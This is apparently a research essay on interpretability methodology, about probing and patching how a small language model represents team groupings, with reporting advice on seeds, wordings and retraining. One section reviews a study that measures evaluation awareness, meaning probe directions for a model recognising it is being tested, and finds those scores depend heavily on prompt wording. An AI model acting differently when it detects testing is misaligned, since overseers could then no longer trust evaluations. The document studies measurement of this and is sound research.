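Replacing "are allies" with "are not rivals" makes the test harder because every sentence in the first two versions then contains "rivals", and only "not" distinguishes friends from opponents. Similarly, the word "kill" can appear in a harmful request or in a harmless question about how to kill a Python process.

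A probe that succeeds on the first two versions but fails on the third would show that the relationship words affect the activations in the roll-call, but not that the model has put the four people into camps. A small model such as Qwen3-0.6B may be unable to infer the camps, so the researcher should also ask it whether Alice and Carol are in the same one. If it can't answer, the probe's failure is only weak evidence of how models represent groupings they do understand.

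## Repeating the test across wordings, seeds and models

Berg and colleagues ran each language-model condition with five seeds. Each seed drew new names and team orders for the same templates, but the model was always the same copy of Qwen3-0.6B. In the other half of their paper, each seed is a new group of agents trained from scratch. Redrawing the names and team orders can show that a result doesn't depend on one particular draw, but showing that training tends to produce the result requires retraining.

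An experimenter can redraw at least six things in the four-name test, and each supports a different claim.

| What changes | What stays the same | What a stable result supports |
|---|---|---|
| Names and team order (the prompt seed) | Templates and model | The split does not depend on who happened to fill which role |
| Templates | Model | The split holds for other wordings of the same relations |
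| Sampled neurons | Prompts and model | The 32 neurons per role were not an unusual selection |
| A probe's starting values and its training prompts | Templates and model | The probe's score does not depend on how its training happened to go |
| The model's training seed | Prompts, architecture and source of training data | Models trained this way tend to give the same result |
| Model size or family | Prompts | The result is not peculiar to Qwen3-0.6B |

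The calculation can include all the neurons, so they don't need redrawing. Each neuron gets eight columns in a table, one per bin, with a mark in the bin that each prompt falls into. Multiplying two such tables gives the counts for all 1,048,576 neuron pairs at once. An ordinary computer can handle the resulting 67 million or so numbers in seconds.

For probes, it helps to list each seed separately, as a table in *When Probing Accuracy Saturates, Fragility Resolves* (2026) does. The table shows that the main run fixed the split between training and test data but left the probe's starting values to chance. Each of the three repeat runs used one seed to set both, so readers can't tell which of the two caused any difference.

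The result of a random control can also depend on its seed. *Spectral Probe-Circuits* (2026) compares switching off selected attention heads with switching off random ones, and repeats the random choice with eight more seeds. In the open research model OLMo 1B, the results stayed within about one percentage point. In Pythia 1B, a large and unexpected effect of the random heads depended mostly on the seed. The paper recommends at least five seeds when a control has a large or surprising effect, and accepts one when the effect is close to zero.

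### Five out of five

The cut found the two described teams in all five sets of prompts. If it succeeds on a share $p$ of all such sets, five successes in a row have probability $p^5$. The exact 95% interval starts where that probability is 2.5%:

$$p^5=0.025\quad\Rightarrow\quad p\approx0.48$$

A method that succeeds on five out of five sets could still fail on about half of new sets. Succeeding on 20 out of 20 would raise the lower limit on its success rate to 83%, and 36 out of 36 would raise it to 90%. Running thousands of short prompts through a model this small takes little compute, so there is little reason to stop at five sets.

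The one-team result is just as imprecise, since one match in five is compatible with any true rate from 0.5% to 72%. That range overlaps with the range for two teams. Fisher's exact test, which compares the two counts directly, gives p = 0.048. For the prompts without labels, where the counts were five and zero, it gives p = 0.008.

A method that ignored the text and split four people at random would match the target with probability 1/7 if it chose among all seven splits, or 1/3 if it always chose an even one. The probability of five matches in a row would be 1 in 16,807 or 1 in 243. The normalised cut tends towards even splits, so 1 in 243 is the safer figure. In the one-team condition, random splitting would give an average of 0.7 or 1.7 matches in five, and the single match observed is consistent with both.

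However, random splitting is easy to rule out. Traces of neighbouring names could also produce the described teams every time, so even 500 successes out of 500 would not be evidence against that explanation.

### Drawing the same texts again

These calculations treat the five sets as independent draws from a large supply of prompts. The size of the supply depends on the number of templates, which Berg and colleagues do not give. If only the names and the team order vary, one template yields 24 × 2 = 48 distinct texts. A set of 200 prompts would then contain nearly all of them:

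$$48\left(1-\left(\tfrac{47}{48}\right)^{200}\right)\approx47.3$$

With a single template, the five sets would therefore contain almost identical data in slightly different proportions.

| Templates | Distinct texts | Average number of distinct texts in a set of 200 | Chance that a prompt also occurs in at least one of the other four sets |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 48 | 47 | Almost 100% |
| 10 | 480 | 164 | 81% |
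| 50 | 2,400 | 192 | 28% |

The problem is worse in conditions where the team order is fixed, because each template then yields only 24 texts and a set of 200 would almost certainly include them all.

With one template, the researcher doesn't need to sample and can run each of the 48 texts once to get an exact answer for that template, with no p-value or interval. Drawing from 20 names instead of four gives 232,560 texts per template, which practically eliminates repeats. But all of these texts have the same wording, so a success rate over prompt seeds would describe only that wording.

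### What the small p-values measure

The paired t-test divides the average difference between two conditions by its standard error:

$$t=\frac{\bar d}{s_d/\sqrt5}$$

Here $\bar d$ is the average difference in S over the five seeds, and $s_d$ is the standard deviation of that difference. In the reassignment test, $\bar d$ is 0.751 and t is 94.3, so $s_d$ must be about 0.018. In the comparison of two labelled teams with one team, $\bar d$ is 0.641, which is nearly as large, but t is only 3.97 because $s_d$ is about 0.36.

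The p-value below 10⁻⁷ for reassignment therefore reflects how little the result changed when the experimenters redrew the names. Using more prompts per set would usually make $s_d$ smaller and t larger, even if the model distinguished the teams no more clearly. The test compares the observed difference with the variation between prompt sets. All those sets came from the same templates, model and layer, so the test can't estimate how much the result would change with a different template.

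### Thirty-six wordings of one contrast

In *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt*, Noël (2026) measured how much wording can matter, though for evaluation awareness (a model's recognition that it is being tested) rather than groupings. Researchers run the model on prompts that announce a test and on prompts that announce ordinary use, then subtract one average activation from the other to get a direction. The model's score is how far the AUROC along that direction is from 0.5, at the layer where the distance is greatest.

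Other researchers had used such scores to ask whether larger models are more aware of tests. Chaudhary and colleagues found that the score rose with model size, while Manek found the opposite.

Noël wrote six announcements of a test and six of ordinary use and combined them into 36 pairs, all with the same task text. Across four Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters, the correlation between the score and the logarithm of model size ranged from −0.99 to +0.94 depending on the pair, and was positive for 21 pairs and negative for 15. The three pairs below share one test announcement, that human supervisors are watching the session.

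| Announcement of ordinary use | Scores from smallest to largest model | Correlation with size |
|---|---|---|
| An agent is halfway through a user's job | 0.170, 0.176, 0.189, 0.217 | +0.94 |
| A production service is answering an app's requests | 0.158, 0.170, 0.247, 0.130 | −0.02 |
| An assistant is having a private everyday chat | 0.242, 0.187, 0.186, 0.188 | −0.82 |

Correlations based on four models are noisy, and noise alone could easily produce both positive and negative values. Noël therefore split the 400 scoring prompts into two halves and calculated each pair's trend in each half. The two sets of trends had a correlation of 0.78, or 0.87 after a standard correction for the smaller samples. The trends therefore differed between wordings but were fairly repeatable for each one. Both positive and negative correlations also appeared in six Qwen3 models and four OLMo-2 models.

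The directions showed the same pattern. Two directions built with the same wording but different task items were nearly identical, with a cosine similarity of 0.9995, while two built with different wordings had a similarity of only 0.37, an angle of about 68 degrees. About 27% of the variation in direction was common to all the wordings.

A researcher who tested only new task items would have concluded that the direction was almost perfectly reproducible. Testing only new names in an old team template has the same limitation, since the names could give the same split every time even if a new template would give a different one.

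### Why more items do not help

To find out where the variation came from, Noël used generalizability theory, which treats a score as a sum of contributions:

$$\text{score}=\text{average}+\text{model}+\text{wording}+\text{item}+(\text{model}\times\text{wording})+(\text{model}\times\text{item})+\cdots$$

The variance of each contribution is called a variance component. The model component was 0.8% of the total, so consistent differences between models accounted for almost none of the variation in a number that researchers had reported as a property of the model.

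A wording that raised every model's score equally would do no harm to comparisons between models. The trouble comes from the model-by-wording term, because a large one means that different wordings rank the models differently. The reliability of a comparison that averages over $k$ wordings and $n$ blocks of items is

$$\text{reliability}=\frac{V_{\text{model}}}{V_{\text{model}}+E},\qquad E=\frac{V_{\text{model}\times\text{wording}}}{k}+\frac{V_{\text{model}\times\text{item}}}{n}+\frac{V_{\text{rest}}}{kn}$$

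where each $V$ is the variance of the term in its subscript and $E$ is the error that remains after averaging. A reliability of 1 would mean a perfectly reliable ranking, and researchers often aim for 0.80.

With one wording and one block of items, the reliability was 0.018. Unlimited items would raise it only to 0.021, because adding items does not reduce the model-by-wording term. Unlimited wordings would raise it to 0.541, but that figure appears to be based on four blocks of items. With one block, the published ratio of 13.4 between the two interaction terms implies a limit of about 0.22, still about ten times 0.021.

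Noël estimates that about nine wordings would give a reliability of 0.80 if the models differ as much as published scores suggest. If they differ only as much as Noël measured, no number of wordings would be enough without more items.

Unstated details of the method mattered even more. Noël wrote 12 versions of the analysis that all fitted the published description. They differed in which layers they searched, whether they counted blank tokens, whether they shortened long prompts and how they encoded line breaks. In a separate breakdown that included these versions, the choice of version accounted for 27.5% of the variance, more than any other component. During the project, a change in line-break encoding alone reversed the sign of a main result.

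The percentages should not be applied to groupings. They come from four models, and in OLMo-2 the model component was 13.1% instead of 0.8%. The scoring prompts were also poorly matched, since a classifier that only counted words could separate the two kinds of prompt with an AUROC of 0.993. Better-matched prompts might make the scores depend less on wording. The four-name test also measures which people one model groups together, rather than how several models rank.

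The reasoning about wordings and items still applies here. Berg and colleagues report R values of 1.086 and 1.16 for two wordings of the same teams. If those values are typical, the standard deviation between wordings is about 0.05. Suppose redrawing the names adds a standard deviation of only 0.01 and the average R is 0.08 above its value for one team.

| Design | Standard error of the average R | Effect divided by standard error |
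|---|---|---|
| One template, five prompt seeds, ignoring wording | 0.0045 | 18 |
| The same data, allowing for variation between wordings | 0.050 | 1.6 |
| Nine templates, one prompt seed each | 0.017 | 4.7 |

The first two rows describe the same experiment, but the effect looks overwhelming for a claim about one template and weak for a claim about descriptions of teams in general. It is an error to treat evidence for the first claim as evidence for the second. In 1973 the psychologist Herbert Clark called this error the language-as-fixed-effect fallacy, after finding it in language research where experimenters tested a few words and drew conclusions about all words.

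Combining parts of sentences only partly solves the problem, because the resulting templates share phrases. Six ways of naming teams and six ways of describing work give 36 templates, but each phrase appears in six of them. Noël found that treating the 36 pairs of announcements as unrelated raised the estimated reliability from 0.257 to 0.629.

Two studies of circuits, the sets of internal connections that a model needs for a task, differ on how much wording matters. In *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026) studied how GPT-2 small matches verbs to singular or plural nouns. The prompt templates fell into two groups, and circuits from different groups shared almost no connections. In *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025) found that paraphrasing changed circuits less than resampling the data did.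 Circuits overlapped by 0.80 on average after paraphrasing and by 0.56 after resampling, where 1 means identical circuits.

Méloux and colleagues did not paraphrase the prompts for the verb task, so their average leaves out the task in which Wu and colleagues found the two separate groups. The results therefore conflict less than they seem to. Méloux and colleagues also found that changing the method could reduce a circuit's overlap with a typical circuit to less than 0.1. For the four-name test, it is sensible to vary both wordings and prompt seeds to see which matters more.

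### Training the model again

A language model's training seed sets its starting weights and the order of its training data. No versions of Qwen3-0.6B retrained with other seeds appear to be public, so we can't tell whether its result is typical of models trained the same way.

Van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025), in *PolyPythias*, provide such versions for Pythia, a family of open research models, with ten training runs at each of five sizes from 14 to 410 million parameters. They trained new probes on each run for seven properties of language, including which words refer to the same thing, and the probes' scores were similar across runs. The models' answers to multiple-choice questions agreed only moderately, with a Cohen's kappa of about 0.5, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect. Two of the ten runs at the largest size were clear outliers, with sudden jumps in training error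 and worse performance.

Two training runs can produce similar probe scores while storing information in different directions. *Polymorphism Is Rotation* (2026) compares nine training runs of Pythia-70m and finds that their activations differ by what looks like a random rotation. Features learned from one run could not reconstruct another run's activations without a correction. A team probe trained on one run would probably fail on another for the same reason, so the researcher has to train a new probe for each run.

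The mutual-information cut is recomputed for each model, but rotation can affect it too. It averages over single neurons, and a rotation can spread a signal from a few neurons across many. Two runs could therefore represent the teams equally clearly but give different values of R.

Training seeds can also change how a model arranges its representations of entities. Yang and Park (2026), in *Pretraining Representation Lottery Determines Fine-tuning Generalization*, trained 278 small models on statements about the relative positions of 5,175 cities. The models' final training errors fell within a 5% band. They then trained each model to calculate angles between cities from the same part of the world, and tested it on combinations that mixed cities in the Americas with cities elsewhere. Accuracy on those combinations ranged from 7% to 50%.

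Yang and Park tested whether the arrangement of the cities was responsible by training two poor models to imitate a good model's activations. Their later accuracy rose to 27% and 28%, compared with about 7% when they imitated the good model's outputs instead. A similar transfer of activations also helped Pythia models with 160 and 410 million parameters combine facts about invented people.

The study shows that two models with similar training error may not arrange people or places alike. It doesn't show that in-prompt groupings vary as much as the city maps, because the models learned the maps in training, whereas the prompt creates Alice's team.

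Fixing the layer in advance is also risky when the training seed changes. Trott (2025), in *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, looked for attention heads that focus on the previous token, which could cause neighbour mixing. Across nine seeds at each of four Pythia sizes, these heads appeared at nearly the same point in training, after about two billion tokens, but their position varied more. In the smallest models, the strongest heads were in layer 3 in some runs and layer 4 in others. A test at a single layer could therefore measure activations from before the mixing in one run and after it in another.

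A training seed controls both the data order and the starting weights, and the two can be varied separately. *Copying Before Suppression* (2026) examines a phase in training when models do worse than chance on a task with a repeated name. It uses nine versions of Pythia-160M: three with a different overall seed, three with only a different data order and three with only different starting weights. The dip occurred in all nine, but its depth varied. The lowest accuracy was 14.7% in one run and 36.3% in another. A study of groupings could use the same nine models and report both whether the split appears and how strong it is.

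Training runs with the same seed can still produce different models. *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (2026) describes new training runs of Pythia-160M on eight GPUs instead of the original 32. The models differed much more than expected from their shared recipe, and one showed far less of the effect under study. Changing the hardware can alter the order of calculations, and the small numerical differences can accumulate over a long training run.

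A direct experiment is feasible now, though none appears to have been published. It would run the four-name test on all ten versions of Pythia-410M, at every layer, with at least nine templates. If all ten gave the described split, the exact 95% confidence interval for the share of models trained this way that do so would be 69% to 100%. The two outliers should stay in the count, because someone who trains a single model can't know beforehand whether it will be an outlier.

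### Other sizes and families

Trying several sizes of Qwen3 would show whether the result holds at other scales, and trying Llama or Pythia would show whether it is particular to Qwen3. For each new model, the researcher should first check whether the names are still single tokens, whether layer 14 is still halfway through the layers, and whether the model can say who is on whose team.

Small models may be less consistent than large ones. *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds* (Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel, 2025) measured how much the next-word predictions of Pythia models differ between training seeds. Late in training, predictions from different seeds slowly became more alike in the larger models but not in the smallest. Predictions of nouns, verbs and rare words differed most. The study compared outputs rather than activations, and its largest model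 has 410 million parameters, somewhat fewer than Qwen3-0.6B.

Claims that a result changes with model size need the most repetition. If the grouping looked stronger in a 4-billion-parameter model than in Qwen3-0.6B, the cause could be size, random variation between training runs, or a template that happened to suit the larger model. Testing several templates would address the last possibility. Separating the effect of size from training variation requires several runs at each size, which Pythia provides only up to 410 million parameters.

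### A reporting checklist

Méloux and colleagues recommend that studies of circuits routinely report how much their results change under resampling and other choices of method. For the four-name test, a report should include:

1. **The texts.** Print every template in full, with the list of names, the number of distinct texts and the share of prompts that occur in more than one set.
2. **The meaning of each seed.** State whether it changes the names, team order, templates, neurons, probe or model. Where possible, use a separate number for each.
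3. **The reading point.** Give the exact model version, the layers, and which mention of each name supplied the activation.
4. **The processing.** Specify the bins, the neurons, the numerical precision, the treatment of blank tokens and line breaks, and any formatting that the software adds to a prompt.
5. **The results for each template.** Publish the six pairwise values and R for all three even splits, before any averaging.
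6. **The unit of repetition.** Say whether "five out of five" counts prompt sets, templates or trained models, and give an exact interval for that unit.
7. **A baseline.** Run the whole procedure on shuffled data and on matched texts without the grouping, and show how much those results vary.
8. **All the models tried.** Include failed and outlying runs, along with each model's answers to simple questions about the teams.
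9. **Changes made after seeing the results.** Noël discloses one such change. An agreement of 0.700 fell short of a threshold of 0.75, and switching to a different measure and threshold reversed the verdict although the underlying numbers were the same. The final version went back to a threshold set in advance.
10. **The scope of the claim.** Name the things that varied. "The split recurred across names in one template on one model" is a different finding from "language models represent teams".

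## Testing whether the model uses the grouping

A split that recurs across names, templates and models may still have no effect on what the model writes. Berg and colleagues point out that their cut lists which names belong together, whereas the total dependence among the four names measures only how strongly they are coupled. An observer can use that list even if the model doesn't. *Probing Classifiers* (2021), a survey of probing, notes that researchers have taken successful probes as evidence that information is of good quality, readable or extractable, all of which describe what an outsider can do with the activations.

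A model can easily contain information it doesn't use. For example, a trace of "Alice" that helped the model predict the word after "Bob" can remain when it is no longer useful, because training does little to remove information that does no harm.

*Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context* defines a representation as inert in a given context if an observer can decode it but it plays no causal role in the model's response. A representation is deployable if it does play a causal role, and flexibly deployable if it also does so in contexts other than the one that produced it.

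### A map that models barely use

Lepori and colleagues reused Park and colleagues' grid of words with three Gemma 3 models and OLMo-2 13B. As these models read a random walk on the grid, their activations came to reflect its layout. The researchers tested whether the models could use the layout for anything else.

In the first experiment, the walk appeared either at the start of the model's own reply or in the user's message. When the model could continue the walk immediately, it reliably chose a legal next word. When a few formatting tokens separated the walk from the answer, it did much worse, although the layout was at least as clear in its activations as in the first case.

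In the second experiment, the prompt also gave pairs of words after the walk that illustrated a move, such as "two steps down", and the model had to apply the same move to a new word. On the 4 × 4 grid, the models were right about 40% of the time.

That is barely better than a model could do without a map. For one-step moves, Lepori and colleagues calculate that picking any word that had appeared next to the given one would score 33.3%. For two-step moves, the six example pairs use 12 of the 16 words and the question uses another, so guessing among the remaining three also scores a third.

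When the prompt listed each word's coordinates, some models scored above 75% on the same grid, so an inability to learn the rule doesn't explain the failures. These scores don't measure how well a model could use its internal map, though, because it can match the listed coordinates directly in the text.

Part of the trouble was that the layout was fainter where the models had to use it. It was weaker in the activations at the words in the example pairs than at the same words in the walk. This would be expected if the layout is a by-product of mixing neighbouring words, as Arditi argues. For teams, the activations at the four names might separate clearly by team in the sentences that describe the teams, but carry little of the grouping when the same names appear in a later question.

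Matsutani and colleagues found that adding worked demonstrations to the prompt raised accuracy in all three Qwen3 models they tested, with 4 to 14 billion parameters, and on all five graphs. Each demonstration had its own walk, example moves and correct answer, with the words (mostly fruits) in new positions. The final question stayed the same. But their distance probe recovered the layout about equally well with no demonstrations and with 32, so a better representation of the layout can't explain the improvement.

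Adding demonstrations changed where in the activations the map lay. Probes trained on prompts with demonstrations did not transfer to prompts without them. The layout also became clearer at the words in the example moves, where Lepori and colleagues had found it faint.

To test whether the model uses the map, Matsutani and colleagues erased the directions that carried it and compared the effect with that of erasing random directions. The table shows the average drop in the log-probability of the correct answer for Qwen3-4B on the 4 × 4 grid. A drop of 0.1 means the probability fell by about a tenth.

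| Directions erased | No demonstrations | 16 demonstrations |
|---|---|---|
| Those carrying the map | 0.117 | 0.106 |
| Random | 0.221 | 0.052 |

With demonstrations in the prompt, erasing the map does slightly less damage than without them, but more relative to erasing random directions. Matsutani and colleagues made the same comparison for 15 combinations of model and graph. The relative damage increased in all 15, significantly in 12, but largely because erasing random directions always did less damage with demonstrations. The damage from erasing the map itself grew in eight cases and shrank in seven. The results suggest that models rely somewhat more on the map with demonstrations, but the increase is much smaller than the accuracy gains alone would imply.

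The models also learned to eliminate candidates. With more demonstrations, they more often chose one of the three words that the examples had not used. Shuffling the walk, which destroys the information about the layout, reduced the Qwen3 models' accuracy only slightly. The accuracy of stronger closed models fell much more, so they must have been using the order of the walk. One of them, GPT-6.1-Terra, answered more than 80% of questions correctly with 32 demonstrations and no written reasoning. In February, Lepori and colleagues had found that GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 models failed on grids even when they could reason at length.

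A model can also answer a team question by elimination. "Who is on Bob's team?" has three possible answers, but only one is left if Carol and Dave are already paired in the prompt. A few worked examples with other names are still worth adding, because a model that fails without them may represent the grouping but not use it. The researcher then has to train any probe on prompts that include the examples.

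### When a stated relation steers the answer

A description of teams states relations outright, whereas a model has to infer them from a random walk. David and Fomin (2026) studied stated relations in *Context Is King*. Their prompts redefined the order of the weekdays with a rule such as "the only valid order is: Wednesday, Monday, ...", and they read the activation at the last token of questions about each day.

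They then compared the distances between the seven days' average activations with the distances that each order predicts. The score is a rank correlation, where 1 is a perfect match. In Gemma-31B the stated order scored 0.87 and the usual order −0.03. In Qwen-9B the usual order still scored higher, at 0.44 against 0.10 for the stated order.

A control by David and Fomin bears directly on groupings. A cycle needs a link from its last item back to its first, and they tested whether naming those two items together is enough to bring them close. They divided the distance between the last and first items by the typical distance between neighbours, so a closed ring scores about 1. In Gemma-31B, naming the two items together did not bring them closer. A plain list scored 2.09, and a list that also named them together scored 2.19. Stating that one follows the other lowered the ratio to 1.09.

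The evidence is weaker in Qwen-27B, where stating the link without naming the two items side by side had little effect. In a separate test with family trees, the representations of siblings were somewhat further apart when the text didn't list the siblings together. Siblings are the study's closest equivalent to teammates, so being named close together in the text probably accounts for part of the similarity between teammates too.

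To test whether the model uses these representations, David and Fomin replaced the activation at the day named in the question with the activation at another day. If the question asked what follows Monday and they inserted Thursday's activation, the model should name the day that follows Thursday in whichever order applied. The table gives the share of patches that had this effect at the best layer for each order. Chance is 14%.

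| Model | Stated order | Usual order | Works at a deep layer, and only at the day's own token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-E2B | 90% | 0% | No |
| Gemma-E4B | 89% | 48% | No |
| Gemma-12B | 100% | 100% | Yes |
| Gemma-31B | 100% | 100% | Yes |
| Qwen-4B | 73% | 100% | No |
| Qwen-9B | 89% | 100% | No |
| Qwen-27B | 100% | 100% | Yes |

A random vector of the same length changed the answer only at the chance rate. The patch changes which day the model looks up, and the larger models look it up in the order the prompt specifies.

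This doesn't show that the models read the answer off a ring. The stated rule lists each day next to its successor, so a model that received Thursday's identity could find "Thursday" in the rule and copy what comes next. David and Fomin acknowledge that their patch doesn't show that the geometry carries the information. Their behavioural results make copying more plausible, because a model that could read positions from a ring should not need to work through the steps one at a time. Asked for the day one to six steps ahead, with no room to reason, Gemma-31B was right 57% of the time and Qwen-27B 44%. When they worked through each step, they scored 100% and 99%.

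The effect of size matters for the four names because Qwen3-0.6B is much smaller than any model in the table. If it failed a test of whether it uses the grouping, that would be only weak evidence about larger models.

### How far an answer can move

Before patching anything, a researcher should measure how much the output depends on the grouping. *Readable, Faithful, Used* (Robbani, 2026) did this for demographic identity in Mistral-7B. It compared the distances between the model's internal representations of 169 groups, such as Democrats aged 18 to 29, with the distances between real groups' answers to Pew surveys. At the best places in the model, the correlation reached about 0.63 after correcting for the search over more than a thousand places.

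The identity in the prompt hardly affected the model's predicted survey answers. Replacing it entirely changed the predictions by about 0.004, while their average error was 0.37 on the same scale. Patching a few activations therefore couldn't be expected to have much effect.

Robbani nevertheless patched all 32 attention heads in a layer at once and found one clear causal effect, for groups defined by race and political ideology. The internal arrangement of these groups matched the surveys poorly (0.30). Groups defined by age and party had the best match (0.63) but showed no effect that survived correction. These results show that an accurate arrangement doesn't guarantee that the model uses it, though six types of group and one model are too few to establish that accuracy and use are unrelated.

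The study also shows how much the choice of independent unit can matter. Each type had 12 pairs of groups and 20 questions per pair. For race and ideology, treating the 240 items as independent gave a p-value of 0.0005 for the best layer, and treating the 12 pairs as the independent units gave 0.066. (The effect that survived was at a layer chosen in advance, with p = 0.002.)

Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu (2026), in *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?*, examined a similar gap between what models encode and what they do. They tested models with 20 to 70 billion parameters on repeated two-player games, a form of poker, and The Chameleon, in which one player, the chameleon, hides not knowing a word that all the others know. Linear probes were more accurate than the models' own stated guesses for four of the five hidden facts, including who the chameleon was.

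Sobotka and colleagues call the probes' readings the models' internal beliefs, which may overstate what the models represent. A probe is trained on the correct answers, so it can compute something that the model does not. For instance, a linear probe can estimate how often an opponent plays A just by adding up the past moves, which the activations contain whether or not the model estimates that frequency.

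They then pushed the activations along the probes' directions. In the repeated games, this moved the models' choices towards the intended ones in around 70% of trials, where chance is 50%. For gpt-oss-20B in poker, the success rate was about chance. Stating the same belief in the prompt had a much stronger influence. The steering may be weak because the model makes little use of the belief, or because the direction that best predicts the belief differs from the one the model uses.

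The models often gave the best move a probability above 0.9 when the prompt listed it first and a much lower probability when the prompt listed it second. Researchers who ask a model about Bob's teammate should therefore rotate the order of the candidates.

### Moving Bob to the other team

The test below is a proposal that no published study appears to have tried on groupings. It resembles the experiments that swapped people's countries, but it changes only the person's team.

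The base text keeps teammates in separate sentences:

"Team Alpha hired Alice. Team Beta hired Carol. Team Alpha hired Bob. Team Beta hired Dave. Bob's teammate is"

The correct answer is Alice. If the model can't give it reliably, with or without worked examples, the test should stop there. The next step is to rewrite the third sentence as "Team Beta hired Bob" and the fourth as "Team Alpha hired Dave". The answer should now be Carol, and the resulting change in the model's output is the largest effect a patch could be expected to have.

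The researcher then takes another text, the donor, and copies its activation at "Bob" in the third sentence into the base text, one layer at a time. Using different people, Erin and Frank, in the donor helps show what the copied activation contains. Nothing after "Bob" can affect that activation, so each donor can end there.

- **Donor 1:** "Team Alpha hired Erin. Team Beta hired Frank. Team Alpha hired Bob"
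- **Donor 2:** "Team Alpha hired Erin. Team Beta hired Frank. Team Beta hired Bob"
- **Donor 3:** "Team Beta hired Erin. Team Alpha hired Frank. Team Alpha hired Bob"

| What the model takes from Bob's activation | Donor 1 | Donor 2 | Donor 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| His team's label | Alice | Carol | Alice |
| The place of his teammate's sentence | Alice | Carol | Carol |
| His teammate's name | Erin | Frank | Frank |
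| Nothing that affects the answer | Alice | Alice | Alice |

Donor 1 checks for damage, since it leaves Bob on the same team. Donor 2 is the main test. Donor 3 separates the team's label from the order of mention. In the third row, the model may be unable to name someone absent from the base text, in which case its answers would show no consistent pattern.

A change in the model's preference is more informative than a count of flipped answers. Let $\Delta$ be the model's score for "Carol" minus its score for "Alice", before it converts scores to probabilities. The share of the possible change that the patch achieves is

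$$\frac{\Delta_{\text{patched}}-\Delta_{\text{base}}}{\Delta_{\text{rewritten}}-\Delta_{\text{base}}}$$

If $\Delta$ is −4 for the base text, +4 for the rewritten text and +2 after the patch, the share is 0.75.

Some of the effect could come from disturbing the activation in any way at all. The difference between donors 2 and 1 isolates the change of team, because the two texts differ in one word. Averaged over many names and templates, it gives a team direction, which the researcher can add to Bob's activation in texts that played no part in computing it. The comparison directions should have the same length:

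1. A random direction.
2. A shuffled-label direction, computed in the same way after assigning the donors to the two teams at random. Kowalyshyn and colleagues used the same control.
3. The difference between two donors that put Bob on the same team but name different people.

The third is the hardest to beat, and the random direction is the easiest. The researcher should also insert the team direction at a neighbouring word, such as "hired", and check that Bob's move doesn't change other facts, such as Dave being on Beta.

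If the patch has no effect, the model may have retrieved the group directly from the word "Alpha" in "Team Alpha hired Bob" when it processed the question. The next patches should therefore cover the label "Alpha", the full stop after "Bob" and the second "Bob" in the question, first separately and then together. Patches at the very last token are less useful because they may transfer an answer the model has already computed.

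Even a successful patch wouldn't show whether the model uses the dependence that Berg and colleagues measured. Their cut produces a number for each pair of people, so it doesn't provide a direction to copy or erase. One way to relate the cut to the team direction is to erase that direction at all four names and run the cut again. If the cut still found the split but the model now answered questions about teammates incorrectly, the cut would be measuring something that those answers don't depend on.

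The label alone can also produce the result in this test. A version without labels could use the text about two camps, in which Alice and Bob are allies and each is a rival of one of the other two, Carol and Dave. The researcher would take Bob's activation in the roll-call from the version that makes him Carol's ally, copy it into this one, and ask who is on Bob's side. "Carol" and "Dave" should both count as a switch, because the copied activation may encode only that Bob is not in Alice's camp.

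### Whom would Bob warn?

A model can name a teammate with little more than a look-up. If it can use the grouping flexibly, the grouping should also affect its answers when it isn't asked about teams directly. For example, the same base text could end with "Bob learns that the other team has copied his team's plans. The first person he warns is".

The expected answer is Alice, and it should change to Carol after a patch that moves Bob to Team Beta. The question doesn't mention Alice, Carol or either team label, so the model has to combine Bob's membership with an ordinary assumption about loyalty. The model may favour Alice because the text mentions her first, so the test should rotate the names and the order of the sentences. A version with the same ending but no teams would show whom the model picks by default.

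If patching the team direction changes the model's answer about Bob's teammate but not its answer about the warning, the model uses the grouping for the first question and perhaps not for the second. To support that conclusion, the model must answer both questions correctly in the unpatched texts, switching to Carol in the rewritten one. Otherwise, the answer about the warning may stay the same because the model doesn't assume that teammates are loyal to each other.

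*Language Models Can Resolve Reference Compositionally, But It's Not Their Native Strength* (Evelo, Fowlie and Paperno, 2026) offers an example of how to test questions that require several steps. Each prompt listed the friends, enemies, parents and children of six people and asked a question like "Who is the friend of the parent of Amber?" The language model had to either name the person or write the question as a formula, such as friend(parent(amber)). Five models released in 2024 and 2025 gave the right formula 95.0% of the time and the right person 79.8%. Their overall accuracy fell from 93.0% for questions with two relations to 82.4% for questions with five.

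In the English version, producing the formula doesn't show that a model uses relations, because the model can get it by rearranging the words of the question. To name the right person, the model has to use the relations. Evelo and colleagues also replaced names and relations with arbitrary letters, so that the usual meaning of "friend" could not help, and accuracy at naming the right person fell to 66.1%.

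The study examined only answers, but a patch would fit its design well. In its four-person example, Amber's friend is Christina, and Christina and Bryan are each other's enemies, so the enemy of Amber's friend is Bryan. If a patch made the model treat Bryan as Amber's friend, the answer should change to Christina. The model would have to combine the patched friendship with an enemy relation from the untouched part of the text. That would be stronger evidence that the model uses the friendship than a patch that changes the answer to "Who is Amber's friend?"

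### Information, use and error

*Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing* (Harding, 2023) applies philosophical work on representation to such experiments. Under Harding's criteria, an internal state represents a property only if it carries information about the property, the model uses that information, and the state can misrepresent the property.

On the simplest theories, a state represents something by carrying information about it. Smoke carries information about fire, and activations could represent a team in much the same way. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024) argues that if carrying information is enough, nothing special prevents language models from representing the world. It also explains why such theories can have trouble accounting for error. In the philosopher Fred Dretske's sense, a state can carry the information that Bob is on Team Alpha only if he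 is, so a theory that always required this could not allow a state to misrepresent his team. Other notions of information do allow error.

*Representation in large language models* rejects the requirement that a representation must be capable of error, arguing that representation and misrepresentation do not explain success and failure by themselves. Whether or not that is right, errors about groupings are useful evidence because they help settle what the activations are about.

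Suppose a text puts Bob on Team Alpha, then mentions that he had lunch with Carol, who is on Team Beta, and the model wrongly names Carol as his teammate. If a reliable probe decodes "Beta" from the activations at Bob's name, they misrepresent his team, which may explain the answer. If it decodes "Alpha", the correct information was available and the model did not use it. The patch from donor 2 deliberately creates the first kind of error by putting a Beta member's activation into a text that specifies Alpha.

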